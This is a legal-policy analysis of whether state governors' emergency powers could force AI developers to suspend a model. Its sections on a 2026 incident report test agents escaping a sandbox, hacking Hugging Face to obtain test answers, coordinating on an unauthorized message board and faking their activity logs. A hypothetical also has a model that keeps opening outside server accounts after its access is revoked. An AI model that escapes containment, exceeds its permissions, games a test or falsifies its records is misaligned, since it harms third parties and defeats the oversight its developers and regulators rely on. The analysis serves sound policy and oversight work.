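# Governors' emergency powers over AI developers headquartered in their states

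## What a governor's order to suspend an AI model would involve

Governors of American states hold special powers in emergencies. Once a governor formally finds that an emergency exists, orders from the governor's office can bind private people and businesses directly: residents must leave a flood zone, bars must close at ten. No court has yet had to decide whether a governor could use the same powers to make an artificial intelligence company switch off one of its models. The question matters most in California, home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It matters too in New York, which has its own law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. (State laws define them by the computing power they use in training and by their revenue.)

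In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach in November, as Newsweek reported in *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). The same week, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for a new state power to order emergency shutdowns. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Until a bill passes, a governor who wanted to suspend a model would have to rely on general emergency statutes, which legislators wrote mostly with fires, floods and epidemics in mind.

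### The police power

A state's police power is its general authority to make rules for health, safety and welfare. Despite the name, police officers have only a small part in it. Building codes, quarantines, restaurant inspections and speed limits all rest on this power.

States hold this authority and the federal government does not because the Constitution gives the federal government only certain powers, such as regulating commerce among the states, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people. Congress can regulate a great deal through its power over commerce, including the AI industry, but every law it passes must rest on a power the Constitution grants. A state legislature can act against a danger without such a grant, unless the federal Constitution, valid federal law or the state's own constitution prohibits it.

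The classic case is *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), in which the US Supreme Court upheld the fine of a man who had refused a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak in Cambridge. The Court treated compulsory vaccination as a proper use of the state's police power, but said judges may still strike down a measure that has no real connection to public health or that plainly invades a constitutional right. Applied to AI, the ruling means that a state can protect its residents without waiting for a federal regulator, but that courts can still review a governor's claim that safety is at stake.

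The police power belongs to the state, however, and not to the governor personally. The legislature ordinarily exercises it by passing laws, and a governor who wants to exercise part of it alone needs a grant of authority. Some states put the governor's emergency authority in their constitutions and others put it in statutes, as the law professor Schwab explains in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, a history that runs from the colonies to COVID-19. Similarly, a president's emergency powers come primarily from Congress and not from the Constitution, as Goitein (2025) notes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. So even a grave danger does not by itself give a governor the authority to deal with it. That authority must already have been granted, and the wording of the grant matters a great deal.

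Legislatures grant governors emergency powers because legislatures act slowly. During emergencies, officials have destroyed private houses and barred people from danger zones. The R Street Institute's *Checks, Balances, and Emergencies* considers whether such decisions should belong to a legislature, which must meet, debate, amend and vote, or to an executive, who can act immediately and alone. Experts disagree about how far to trust the executive. Schwab, a former general counsel to the state of Pennsylvania, thinks legislatures overreacted to the pandemic when they cut back governors' powers in many states, including New York. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, worries instead that fear of an AI catastrophe will make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. The two positions are closer than they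 look, because Schwab defends governors' powers in disasters that have visibly arrived. Frazier's objection is strongest when a governor acts on warning signs, as one may have to with an AI model.

### Statutes, executive orders and emergency orders

The kind of document a governor has signed matters a great deal to a company that has to decide whether to obey it, though news reports tend to call any such document an "order".

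A statute, which the legislature passes and the governor signs, can put duties directly on private companies. The main example for AI is California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026. It imposes disclosure duties on large frontier developers, which must publish a framework describing how they manage the risks of their models and send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using those models internally. A California Assembly committee analysis of the bill's July 2025 version stressed that it did not require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required this, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

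An ordinary executive order binds only the state's own agencies, because the governor is their superior. Newsom's order of September 18, 2026, for example, commands no AI company to do anything, so no AI company could violate it. Its recitals describe apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that defeated security protocols and hacked other companies, in some instances undetected for months. The order requires the Government Operations Agency to set up an application process for independent AI auditors by May 2027. It also gave the agency until November 16, 2026 to send the governor recommendations on several possible changes to the law, including a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, observed that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. But it revived them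 only as subjects for study. CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) that the order does not require a shutoff yet.

Executive orders can still hurt a company indirectly, through the state's purchasing. In *Executive Order N-5-26* (March 2026), the Governor of California asked officials to recommend reforms to the rules under which the state suspends contractors or makes them ineligible for state work. A developer suspended or made ineligible under such rules would lose the state as a customer but could keep selling to everyone else.

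A governor first issues an emergency proclamation (New York calls it a declaration), a formal finding that an emergency exists, which activates powers the legislature has set out in advance. The governor can then use those powers to issue binding instructions to private parties as well as agencies, within hours and without a vote. According to Schwab, all fifty governors used emergency measures during the COVID-19 pandemic, and many of the powers had never been used that way before. Reason's *The Lockdown Showdown* (2022) describes how Andrew Cuomo of New York set curfews and required bars to sell food if they wanted to serve alcohol, and how Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan limited what shops could sell to products necessary for the safety, sanitation and basic operation of homes. These orders are the nearest precedents for an order to an AI company, since they required lawful businesses to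 stop selling lawful things for a time. The comparison is limited, however, because a governor closing bars in Albany was regulating premises inside the state, where the customers and the danger were too.

Emergency statutes often also let a governor temporarily suspend state laws or rules, a power that is easy to confuse with the power to command. A governor might suspend a licensing rule, for instance, so that nurses from other states can work in a crowded hospital. Suspending a law can remove a legal duty but not create one. No state requires a company to hold a license before it runs an AI model, so a governor cannot stop a model by revoking a license and instead needs authority to give orders to a private company.

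No governor appears to have used emergency powers to order an AI developer to suspend a model. Web and news searches in December 2026 found no such order. They could have missed an obscure one, but an order that took a well-known model offline would almost certainly have been reported. Governors have so far issued ordinary, non-emergency orders. *Governors take major actions on AI* (Teale, 2026) covers Newsom's September order and one from Abigail Spanberger of Virginia that tightens standards for data centers. Newsom expressed "grave concerns about potential threats to public safety" but proclaimed no emergency. His choice is suggestive, but it does not show that he lacked the power, since he may have thought using it unnecessary or testing it unwise.

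### An imagined case and three orders

There is no real order to examine, so it helps to invent one detailed enough for a court to assess.

Suppose a company in San Francisco sells access to a frontier model through a chat app and an interface that other businesses build into their products. Its engineers also use the model around the clock to write code and run experiments. One Monday, the company learns from its monitoring logs that copies of the model have been opening accounts on outside servers unprompted, and have continued after engineers revoked their access. The company reports the incident to Cal OES. State officials ask it to withdraw the model while outside experts investigate. The company declines, saying that it has fixed the fault, that nobody has been harmed, and that hospitals and banks depend on the service. The governor's technical advisers think the fix has probably failed,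 but they cannot be sure because they are relying on the company's own summary.

The company's refusal matters because the governor would have nothing to order if it had agreed to withdraw the model. The shutdown power that California officials now propose is likewise meant for companies that refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

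The governor proclaims an emergency and considers three orders. Each names the company and the model and lasts 14 days, so they differ only in what the company has to stop.

The in-state access order requires the company to block the model for users in California. The model keeps running, and users outside the state, such as those in Nevada, can still use it.

The worldwide service order requires the company to stop serving the model to anyone, anywhere. The chat app stops working, and so does every product that other organizations, such as a hospital in Ohio or a bank in Frankfurt, have built on the model. The company's staff may still use the model and continue training it.

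The development order requires the company to stop training the model and stop using it internally, wherever the servers are. On its own, it does not affect paying customers. A governor could issue it together with the worldwide service order, but the legal objections to the two differ enough that they need separate treatment.

The in-state access order is the easiest to defend in court, but it may be the least worth issuing. It would do very little about the danger, because a model doesn't need customers in California to open accounts on outside servers. The worldwide service order would stop whatever the model does in the course of work for customers, but it would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were being tested inside the company. Only the development order would cover that sort of activity. It would also intrude furthest into a company's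 private work, much of which may take place on machines in other states.

### What the order would have to survive

The company would probably sue at once. A judge would consider several separate issues, and could block the order if it failed on any one of them.

1. Is there an emergency? The statute defines the term, and the facts must fit the definition. In the imagined case the harm has not happened yet, and most of the evidence is in the hands of the company that disputes it.

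2. Does the statute grant the power? A genuine emergency does not help a governor whose statute allows only the suspension of laws, or allows commands to private parties only of certain kinds.

3. Can anyone carry the order out? All three orders bind people, namely the company and its staff. None of them binds the model. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and whoever holds a copy can run it. If a copy has already reached a server that the company does not control, the company could obey the worldwide service order and the development order to the letter while that copy kept running.

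4. Does federal law or the Constitution forbid it? There are three main objections. The dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce, stops states from discriminating against that commerce or burdening it unduly. The First Amendment makes courts presume that a prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops speech before it happens, is unconstitutional, and the company would argue that a model's output is speech. And under the doctrine of preemption, valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it.

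5. How fast will a court decide?

Timing may decide the outcome whether or not the order is lawful, because fourteen days is a short time in litigation. If a judge blocks the order on the second day, the model keeps running through the period the governor was worried about, even if an appeals court later finds that the governor was right. If the judge declines to block it, an order with serious legal defects can expire before any higher court has ruled on it. Much would depend on a first hearing held within days, with little evidence, before a judge who might never have dealt with an AI model.

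The first two matters on the list are questions of state law, and the answers will differ between California and New York even on identical facts. The objections in the fourth are federal and apply in every state. Courts generally avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on narrower grounds, so a court might strike down an order with a weak basis in the state's emergency statute without considering the First Amendment. A governor's lawyers would therefore have to start with whether a model that has so far hurt nobody can meet the statute's definition of an emergency.

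## When an AI incident counts as an emergency

California and New York both count attacks on computers among the possible causes of an emergency. A company that sued would therefore argue less about what caused the danger than about whether the danger existed yet and whether it threatened anyone in the state.

### California's definition

The California Emergency Services Act lets the governor proclaim a state of emergency, a term that section 8558(b) of the Government Code defines. In the copy of the code that the City of Berkeley publishes online, the definition requires:

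- a disaster, or "extreme peril to the safety of persons and property within the state";
- a cause, such as fire, flood, epidemic, riot or cyberterrorism, or "other conditions" (labor disputes do not count, and enemy attacks have their own category);
- a danger so large that it is, or is likely to be, beyond the control of any single city or county; and
- a need for "the combined forces of a mutual aid region or regions" to combat it.

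The cause is the easiest of these to show. *SB532*, a California bill from the 2017–2018 session, added cyberterrorism to the list. An AI agent that breaks into computers does something similar, but terrorism usually implies a person who wants to frighten or coerce, and an agent that strays while carrying out a task may have no such aim. The governor could avoid that argument by relying on the words "other conditions". Newsom read those words broadly in 2025, when he vetoed a bill to add landslides to the list. In his veto message, quoted in the legislative analysis of *AB 986* (2025), he treated the listed causes as examples and said the definition already covered "comparable events". Courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things like those listed, so a company could argue that an AI model is not comparable to a landslide. The company would probably lose this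 point, because the list also includes sudden energy shortages and so has never been limited to natural disasters.

The company would have a better argument about timing. In the definition, "likely" applies to the scale of the danger and the need for mutual aid, but not to the peril itself, which must exist when the governor signs. But peril means exposure to harm that has not yet happened, so a town with a wildfire two miles upwind is in peril before any house burns. The list of causes also includes a governor's warning of an earthquake or volcanic prediction, which a governor would cite to show that a forecast can be enough. The company would answer that legislators included forecasts only for earthquakes and volcanoes.

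The better reading is probably that the source of the danger must exist now, even if the damage lies ahead, so a model's abilities alone would make a weak case for an emergency. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its forthcoming Astra model had reached a critical safety threshold, meaning that it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own (Fortune, 2026). The company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. Such an announcement is good evidence that a model could do great damage, but not that it is about to. The governor in the imagined case has stronger evidence, because the San Francisco company's model has already opened accounts on outside servers and carried on after engineers revoked its access.

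The location of the harm matters too. "Within the state" could describe either the persons and property in danger or the place where the dangerous conditions exist. On the first reading, a threat to a bank in Frankfurt does not count, even if the model runs in San Francisco. On the second, a model in San Francisco might qualify whoever its victims are. Even then, the governor would need evidence that some part of California was at risk, because Government Code section 8625 allows a proclamation only for "an area affected or likely to be affected". Neither section requires that most of the harm fall in California, however, so a model that threatened hospitals everywhere could justify a proclamation because of the threat to those in California.

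Section 8625 also requires the governor to find that the conditions in the definition exist. The governor must then either have a request from a city or county or find that local authority is inadequate. A governor could easily find local authority inadequate in an AI incident, since no county has the staff or equipment to contain a frontier model.

### How far the prison case stretched the definition

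The mutual aid requirement seems the worst fit for an AI incident. California's six mutual aid regions are groups of counties through which state and local governments share people and equipment in a disaster, and shared equipment such as fire engines would not help retrieve a model from a server. But the California Court of Appeal read the requirement loosely in *Cal. Correctional Peace Officers' Assn. v. Schwarzenegger* (2008), when it upheld an emergency proclamation about overcrowding in the state's own prisons.

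California's prisons held a record 166,000 inmates, more than 15,000 of them in gymnasiums, dayrooms and other spaces not designed as housing. The legislature rejected Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's proposed legislation and took no action in the special session he then called. In October 2006 he proclaimed an emergency, and the prisons department signed contracts to move inmates to private prisons in other states. The prison officers' union sued. It accepted the governor's facts but argued that the Emergency Services Act was meant for acute events that begin at an observable time, and for problems that local governments would normally handle. One officer stated that crowding at his prison was chronic and had not grown noticeably worse for months. The trial judge ruled for the union, reasoning that the prisons were solely the state's responsibility.

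The Court of Appeal reversed. It held that a danger on state property can qualify if it is likely to spread to areas that local governments run. It also held that mutual aid need only be likely to become necessary, and it was lenient about how a governor could show this. The prisons had stopped taking some convicted felons from county jails, so counties were already housing the state's prisoners. Infections might pass from inmates to guards and visitors and then to the public, who would turn to local health services. Sewage spills threatened drinking water. The proclamation contained no express finding about mutual aid, but the court inferred one from the facts in the proclamation.

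A governor's lawyers could make a similar argument about AI. Agents that can break into a technology company may be able to break into a hospital or a water utility, and local doctors, police and engineers would have to respond to a failure there. The prison case also rules out two objections the company might raise, that the danger had built up slowly and that the governor was acting after the legislature had declined to.

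The prison decision is strong authority that an unusual kind of condition can be an emergency, but weak authority that a feared one can. Every causal chain in that case started from something that had already happened, such as a blackout, a spill or an early release, and the union disputed none of those events. In the imagined case, the chain starts from a prediction that the company's fix has failed, which the company disputes. The prison case also didn't involve an unwilling private business. The definition of an emergency is the same either way, but a judge may look harder at the facts when a company stands to lose two weeks of revenue.

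### New York's definition

New York's wording favors the governor more. New York Executive Law's *Natural and man-made disasters; policy; definitions* defines a "disaster" as the occurrence or "imminent, impending or urgent threat" of widespread or severe damage, injury, or loss of life or property. The cause may be natural or man-made, and the listed examples include a "cyber event", which, unlike cyberterrorism, does not have to involve a terrorist. The definition has no mutual aid requirement. A threat can also be urgent even if nobody knows when the harm would occur, which matters for a model that may have copied itself elsewhere and might do nothing for months.

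The required finding is also easier to make in New York than in California. New York Executive Law's *State declaration of disaster emergency* requires the governor to find that a disaster "has occurred or may be imminent" and that local governments cannot respond adequately. Since the law counts a threat as a disaster, a governor could argue that a serious threat that may be imminent is enough. A court might well reject that argument because it would allow a declaration based on the mere possibility of a threat. But even on a stricter reading, New York's statute plainly covers harm that has not yet occurred, while California's covers it only by inference.

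Harm outside the state is less of an obstacle under the text of New York's definition, because it has no equivalent of "within the state". But the declaration must describe the affected area, and it would be odd to find that New York's local governments could not cope with damage in Ohio. So, as in California, a governor would need some of the threatened people or property to be in the state, but not most of them.

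The choice among the three orders does not change either definition, but it affects which danger the governor has to prove. An in-state access order makes sense if people in the state might use the model to do harm. To support the development order, the governor would need evidence that the model is dangerous inside the company, with no customer involved. A proclamation about customer misuse would give the development order little factual support, even if the proclamation itself was valid. For the worldwide service order, the governor would also have to explain how customers in Ohio or Frankfurt endanger people in the governor's state.

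### How the governor would find out

Unlike a flood, an AI incident inside a company may be visible only to that company, so the governor's finding that an emergency exists will often depend on what the company is required to report.

California's SB 53 makes frontier developers report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES. In the law as the California Legislature enacted it, the term covers four things:

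1. someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm (such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident);
3. a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results; or
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to produce that behavior.

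Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that must be reported before anyone has been harmed. The company in the imagined case reported to Cal OES, but it could have argued that it didn't have to, because its model had hurt nobody and continuing after engineers revoked access is clearer evidence of disobedience than of deception.

A developer ordinarily has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours, but it can report to any appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency. A developer might therefore meet the 24-hour rule by calling the FBI and not tell Cal OES for two weeks. A proposed 48-hour deadline would shorten that wait. Under the text published by the legal database Counsel Stack, Cal OES may pass reports to the governor but does not have to. It surely would pass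 on anything alarming, since it is the governor's own emergency office. Under California Government Code section 8588, its director can proclaim an emergency in the governor's name when the governor cannot be reached.

New York's rules start on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, a shorter deadline than California's, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, according to New York General Business Law's *Reporting*. New York uses the same definition of an incident as California and the same 24-hour rule. But the reports go to an office that the New York State Legislature placed inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. That office can choose whether to share them with other parts of government, so they will reach the people who would draft an emergency declaration less directly than in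 California. An earlier version of the law, as JD Supra described it, covered more kinds of incident and sent the reports to the attorney general and the state's emergency services agency.

In both states a report contains only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A governor drafting an order would want to know more, such as whether the incident is over, whether copies of the model exist elsewhere, and what the company has tried. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but they do not have to. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that states need investigative powers and the authority to write more detailed reporting rules. They also point out that deciding whether an incident qualifies often requires the information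 that a report should supply.

New York and California also require large developers to file summaries of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months. These summaries could give a governor early notice of a dangerous model. But three months is a long time in AI development, and a company's summary of its own assessment would be weak evidence in court.

### The Hugging Face break-in

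A real test case arose in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. They also used a small number of accounts on other services. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. About 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

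A governor who wanted to call this an emergency would have had facts to support it. It was plainly a cyber event, and OpenAI called it unprecedented. The company had lost control of its agents without noticing, so nobody could say with confidence what they might attack next. A coalition of state attorneys general later asserted that OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products posed an "imminent risk of substantial harm to their states", in the words of the Iowa Attorney General. That wording is close to New York's statute, though attorneys general do not have to prove what they assert when writing to a company.

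The case against calling the incident an emergency is stronger, at least for California. The agents injured nobody, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, with no help from any county. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, which is an alarming sign of what such systems can do but does not amount to extreme peril to Californians. Hugging Face is based in New York, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. The best-documented victim was therefore in New York, where the definition of an emergency is easier to meet, while the developer has its headquarters in California.

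The attack was also over by the time officials could have acted. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model and restricted access to it. A July proclamation would have had to rest on the chance that other OpenAI models would cause a second escape. That argument became stronger in August, when OpenAI announced Astra's abilities and more came out about how long the company had missed the warning signs. Even then, a California court would probably have wanted some evidence that another escape was under way or close, though a New York court might have accepted less.

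The timeline of the Hugging Face breach bears on when the state could have known about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that an internal team saw an agent using the message board about a month before June 27, and also saw agents going online without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that the agents tried to break out around July 9 and were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, two people told Reuters that OpenAI realized its own agent was responsible only after Hugging Face published a post about the attack on July 16. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on July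 21.

If the incident had been reportable and OpenAI had discovered it on July 16, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 31, ten days after the company's public announcement. New York's 72-hour deadline, had it applied, would have fallen on July 19, six days after the intrusion stopped. If the June 27 alert had counted as the discovery, New York's deadline would have been June 30, more than a week before the breakout, and California's would have been July 12, in the middle of the attack. Whether a state learns of an incident in time therefore depends at least as much on which event counts as the discovery as on the number of days allowed.

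The reporting deadline was never triggered. A Cal OES official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local reported. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributed this partly to the law's exclusion of the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable whether the incident met the law's deception requirement, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they did. METR's investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, so that requirement now looks easier to meet. The official's conclusion is still defensible, because it is doubtful that an attack with no injuries showed a materially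 greater risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

The state had other ways to learn of the attack. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED, which did not specify which ones or when. According to a secondhand account in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta said his office had been involved "since the start". Neither statement shows that anyone in state government knew before the attack ended.

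Bonta also opened an investigation of the hack, as Mission Local reported, before the November lawsuit that Newsweek described. Neither step requires an emergency proclamation, so neither suggests that officials saw an emergency. The investigation may still show whether OpenAI responded properly to what it knew, which a governor would have needed to know in June. METR's investigators had agreed not to examine that question, but an attorney general can subpoena the company's documents.

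## What California's Emergency Services Act lets a governor order

A valid proclamation gives California's governor several powers under the Emergency Services Act of 1970, but most would not support an order to switch off a model. To justify such an order, the governor would rely almost entirely on section 8627 of the Government Code, a short provision derived from a 1943 law passed when legislators feared a Japanese attack on the state.

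### The powers that fall short

Government Code section 8567 lets the governor make "orders and regulations" to carry out the Act. They have the force of law and take effect as soon as the governor issues them in writing. But they must be necessary to carry out some other part of the Act, so the governor has to find the power to stop an AI model in one of those other parts. The leading case on the Act, the California Court of Appeal's *Gavin Newsom v. The Superior Court of Sutter County* (2021), which lawyers call *Gallagher* after one of the challengers, supports this interpretation. *Gallagher* notes that the legislature gave these orders the force of law without calling them law, and concludes that section 8567 does not by itself let a governor make or amend statutes.

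Section 8571 lets the governor suspend regulatory statutes, statutes on how the state conducts its own business, and agency rules if strict compliance would hinder the emergency response. Newsom's lawyers argued in *Gallagher* that it would be absurd to let a governor suspend a law but not replace it with something better suited to the emergency. The court held that the word "suspend" was clear and that the section does not let a governor write new laws, even helpful ones. A governor therefore cannot use this power to stop a model, but could, for example, suspend contracting rules to hire outside experts overnight in an AI emergency. Governors often suspend these rules after wildfires so that agencies can buy what they need quickly, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving Legislative Oversight of Emergency Authorities* (2025).

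Commandeering looks more promising. California's *Government Code section 8572* lets the governor "commandeer or utilize" any private property or personnel the governor considers necessary, and requires the state to pay their reasonable value. A governor could try to commandeer the model and the engineers who run it, then leave the model idle. The text may allow this, because "commandeer" is an alternative to "utilize" and so may not require the state to use what it takes. But this would be a clumsy way to stop a model, because the state would have to take charge of a system its own staff do not know how to operate and pay for two weeks' control of it.

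Commandeering might be more useful for getting information. In theory, the governor could commandeer a few of the company's engineers and the servers that hold its logs to find out whether the fix has failed.

The governor may not commandeer a newspaper, a newspaper wire service, or a radio or television station. A chatbot that answers questions about the news is none of these, though its developer might still claim the same protection. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Special Analysis* describes broader wording in other states, including an Alabama exception that covers "other news publications" and an Alaska provision that protects the dissemination of news and comment generally. In California, a company defending its model as speech would do better to rely on the First Amendment than on the state's exception.

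### The wartime clause

During a state of emergency, California's *Government Code section 8627* gives the governor complete authority over state agencies and the right to exercise all the state's police power "within the area designated". The governor must use this power to carry out the purposes of the Act, and may issue whatever orders the governor "deems necessary".

These words come almost unchanged from the California War Powers Act of 1943, according to the attorney Daniel Bromberg in SCOCAblog's *It's time to amend the Emergency Services Act*. Legislators wanted the state to be able to survive an attack without declaring martial law and suspending civilian government. The governor kept similar powers under a 1945 disaster law, according to Goodman (2020) in *1970 law gives Newsom sweeping powers in a state of emergency*. In 1970 the legislature moved them into the present Act. The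 Assembly approved the final bill unanimously and Governor Ronald Reagan signed it. Goodman found little mention of it in newspapers of the time.

This origin helps explain why the grant is so general. Legislators planning for an invasion in 1943 could not list every order a governor might need to give, so they handed over the state's whole power. Such a general grant can cover dangers they never imagined, and a governor's lawyers would argue that AI is one of them. The lawyers could make that case without finding a word like "software" in the Act, as long as they showed that a state may stop a dangerous model to protect its residents.

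The company could instead argue from the same history that legislators knew how to authorize action beyond California's borders and did so only for war. The 1970 Act still has a separate wartime power, the California Legislature's *Government Code section 8620*, whose wording is nearly identical to section 8627. In the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services' *California Emergency Services Act* (2015), an edition of the statute, the wartime article has a section on exercising powers outside the state's territory, but the article on other emergencies does not. This argument would matter little to an in-state access order but a great deal to the other two orders.

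### *Gallagher* and the power to make law

In *Gallagher*, a dispute over voting by mail, the court decided whether "all police power" includes the power to make new rules for private people or only the power to enforce existing ones.

In the spring of 2020, the chairs of the legislature's election committees asked Newsom to order mail ballots for all voters while they worked on a bill, and he did so in May. In June he issued a second order, which overrode parts of the Elections Code for the November election and required, for example, at least one polling place per 10,000 registered voters, open for four days. Assembly members James Gallagher and Kevin Kiley sued over the June order. A Sutter County judge suspended it the next day, and the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in July because the governor had not received proper notice.

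A second judge then held a trial on documents alone. In November, she declared the June order void and permanently barred Newsom from using the Act to change statutes or make new ones. The injunction affected much more than elections, because by then he had issued more than 50 orders that changed statutes. She reasoned that section 8627 refers back to section 8567, which mentions only "orders and regulations", and that a broader interpretation might violate the separation of powers in the state constitution. Under that ruling, a governor could have directed state agencies to respond to an AI incident but could hardly have created a new duty for a developer to stop its model.

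The California Court of Appeal put the injunction on hold within days and reversed it in May 2021. By then the election was over and new statutes had replaced the June order, so the court dismissed that part of the case as moot, but it still ruled on governors' powers in general. It held that "police power" ordinarily means the power to legislate, and that section 8627 therefore plainly lets a governor make rules as a legislature would. It read the reference to section 8567 as only specifying the procedure for the governor to follow. The judges said courts may interpret a statute cautiously to avoid a constitutional problem only when the statute is ambiguous, and they found no ambiguity in this one.

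The court therefore had to decide whether section 8627 unconstitutionally delegates legislative power to the governor. California's constitution forbids people who hold executive power to exercise legislative power unless the constitution itself permits it. Courts still let the legislature delegate some rulemaking if it settles the fundamental policy and gives adequate direction for carrying it out. Section 8627 contains no express standards, but the court found an implied one in the Act's purpose of providing a coordinated response to emergencies. It also thought safeguards against arbitrary use mattered more than standards, and it relied on the governor's duty to end an emergency as soon as conditions allow and the legislature's power to end one at any time. The Michigan Supreme Court had struck down an emergency statute in October 2020, but the California court distinguished that case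 because the Michigan statute did not let the legislature end the emergency.

The objection to this reasoning is that a purpose as broad as coordination can justify nearly anything. SCOCAblog's *Does California still have a meaningful separation of powers doctrine* treats *Gallagher* as the best evidence that California's limits on delegation have almost no force. Hiltachk, Hildreth and colleagues (2021) called the safeguards illusory in *Verified Petition for Review*, which asked the California Supreme Court to take the case. They wrote that legislators who dislike one order must either end an emergency that may still be real or accept the order.

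The safeguards would be even weaker for a 14-day order, because both houses would have to agree on a resolution within two weeks and the legislature is in recess for several months of the year. But the main fear in *Gallagher* was a governor who legislates indefinitely, and a two-week order about one model transfers much less power than three years of pandemic rules. A court that accepted the delegation for the pandemic would be unlikely to reject it here.

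The California Supreme Court declined to hear the case in August 2021, the law firm Horvitz & Levy (2021) reported. Declining review does not endorse a decision, so the court could still rule the other way. Until it does, *Gallagher* binds trial judges throughout California, including any San Francisco judge who heard the company's lawsuit. The appeals court for San Francisco is in a different district and could disagree.

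### Pandemic closures as a precedent

An order about polling places mostly instructs county officials. The California Court of Appeal's *Ghost Golf, Inc. v. Gavin Newsom* (2024) is a closer precedent for an AI order because it concerned private businesses that the state had closed.

Ghost Golf ran an indoor miniature golf course in Fresno County. From August 2020, the state assigned each county a color every week based on its estimated risk of COVID-19 transmission. Indoor golf had to stay closed in purple and red counties, but could open at a quarter of capacity in orange counties and half capacity in yellow ones. Ghost Golf and a Mexican restaurant in Kern County sued, arguing that in an emergency section 8627 gives the governor only direct control of the executive branch and the power to enforce existing law. The court rejected this argument and followed *Gallagher*. It added that courts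 can review how a governor uses the Act, a safeguard the earlier judges had not mentioned.

*Ghost Golf* is especially helpful to a governor because the court held that the Emergency Services Act was enough by itself to authorize closures. Earlier challenges to closures had largely failed, Bromberg notes, partly because the Department of Public Health has its own statutory power to control infectious disease, which left open whether the Act alone was enough. The *Ghost Golf* court did not consider the department's power. No California agency has a comparable power over AI models, so a governor who wanted to stop one would need that holding.

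The restrictions were also severe. Paulose and Wake, in their 2024 *Petition for Review* for the businesses, report that Ghost Golf stayed closed for more than a year. They also complain that the distinctions between businesses were arbitrary. In red counties, movie theaters could fill a quarter of their seats and gyms could open at a tenth of capacity, but a golf course could not admit any customers. Going 14 days without one product looks modest by comparison, at least in length.

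But the court in *Ghost Golf* decided only the scope of the governor's power, not whether closing miniature golf courses made sense. It said it could do this without examining the details of the color system, which the state had also withdrawn three years earlier. The case therefore establishes that a governor may close businesses, but a company can still argue that a particular order has too little to do with the danger.

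Pandemic closures also differ from the imagined AI orders because they applied to whole categories of business, while each of these orders names one company. *Gallagher* and *Ghost Golf* upheld a power to make rules, and a command to a single company looks more like a verdict. The company could also argue that California's constitution forbids the legislature to pass a special law where a general one would do, and that a governor using the legislature's power should be bound by the same limits. This objection probably would not defeat the order, since states have always used the police power against individual hazards, such as a building about to collapse. A careful governor could also write the order to cover any model that keeps opening outside accounts after its developer has revoked its access. That order might apply to only one model in practice, but a judge would find it easier to defend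 as a rule.

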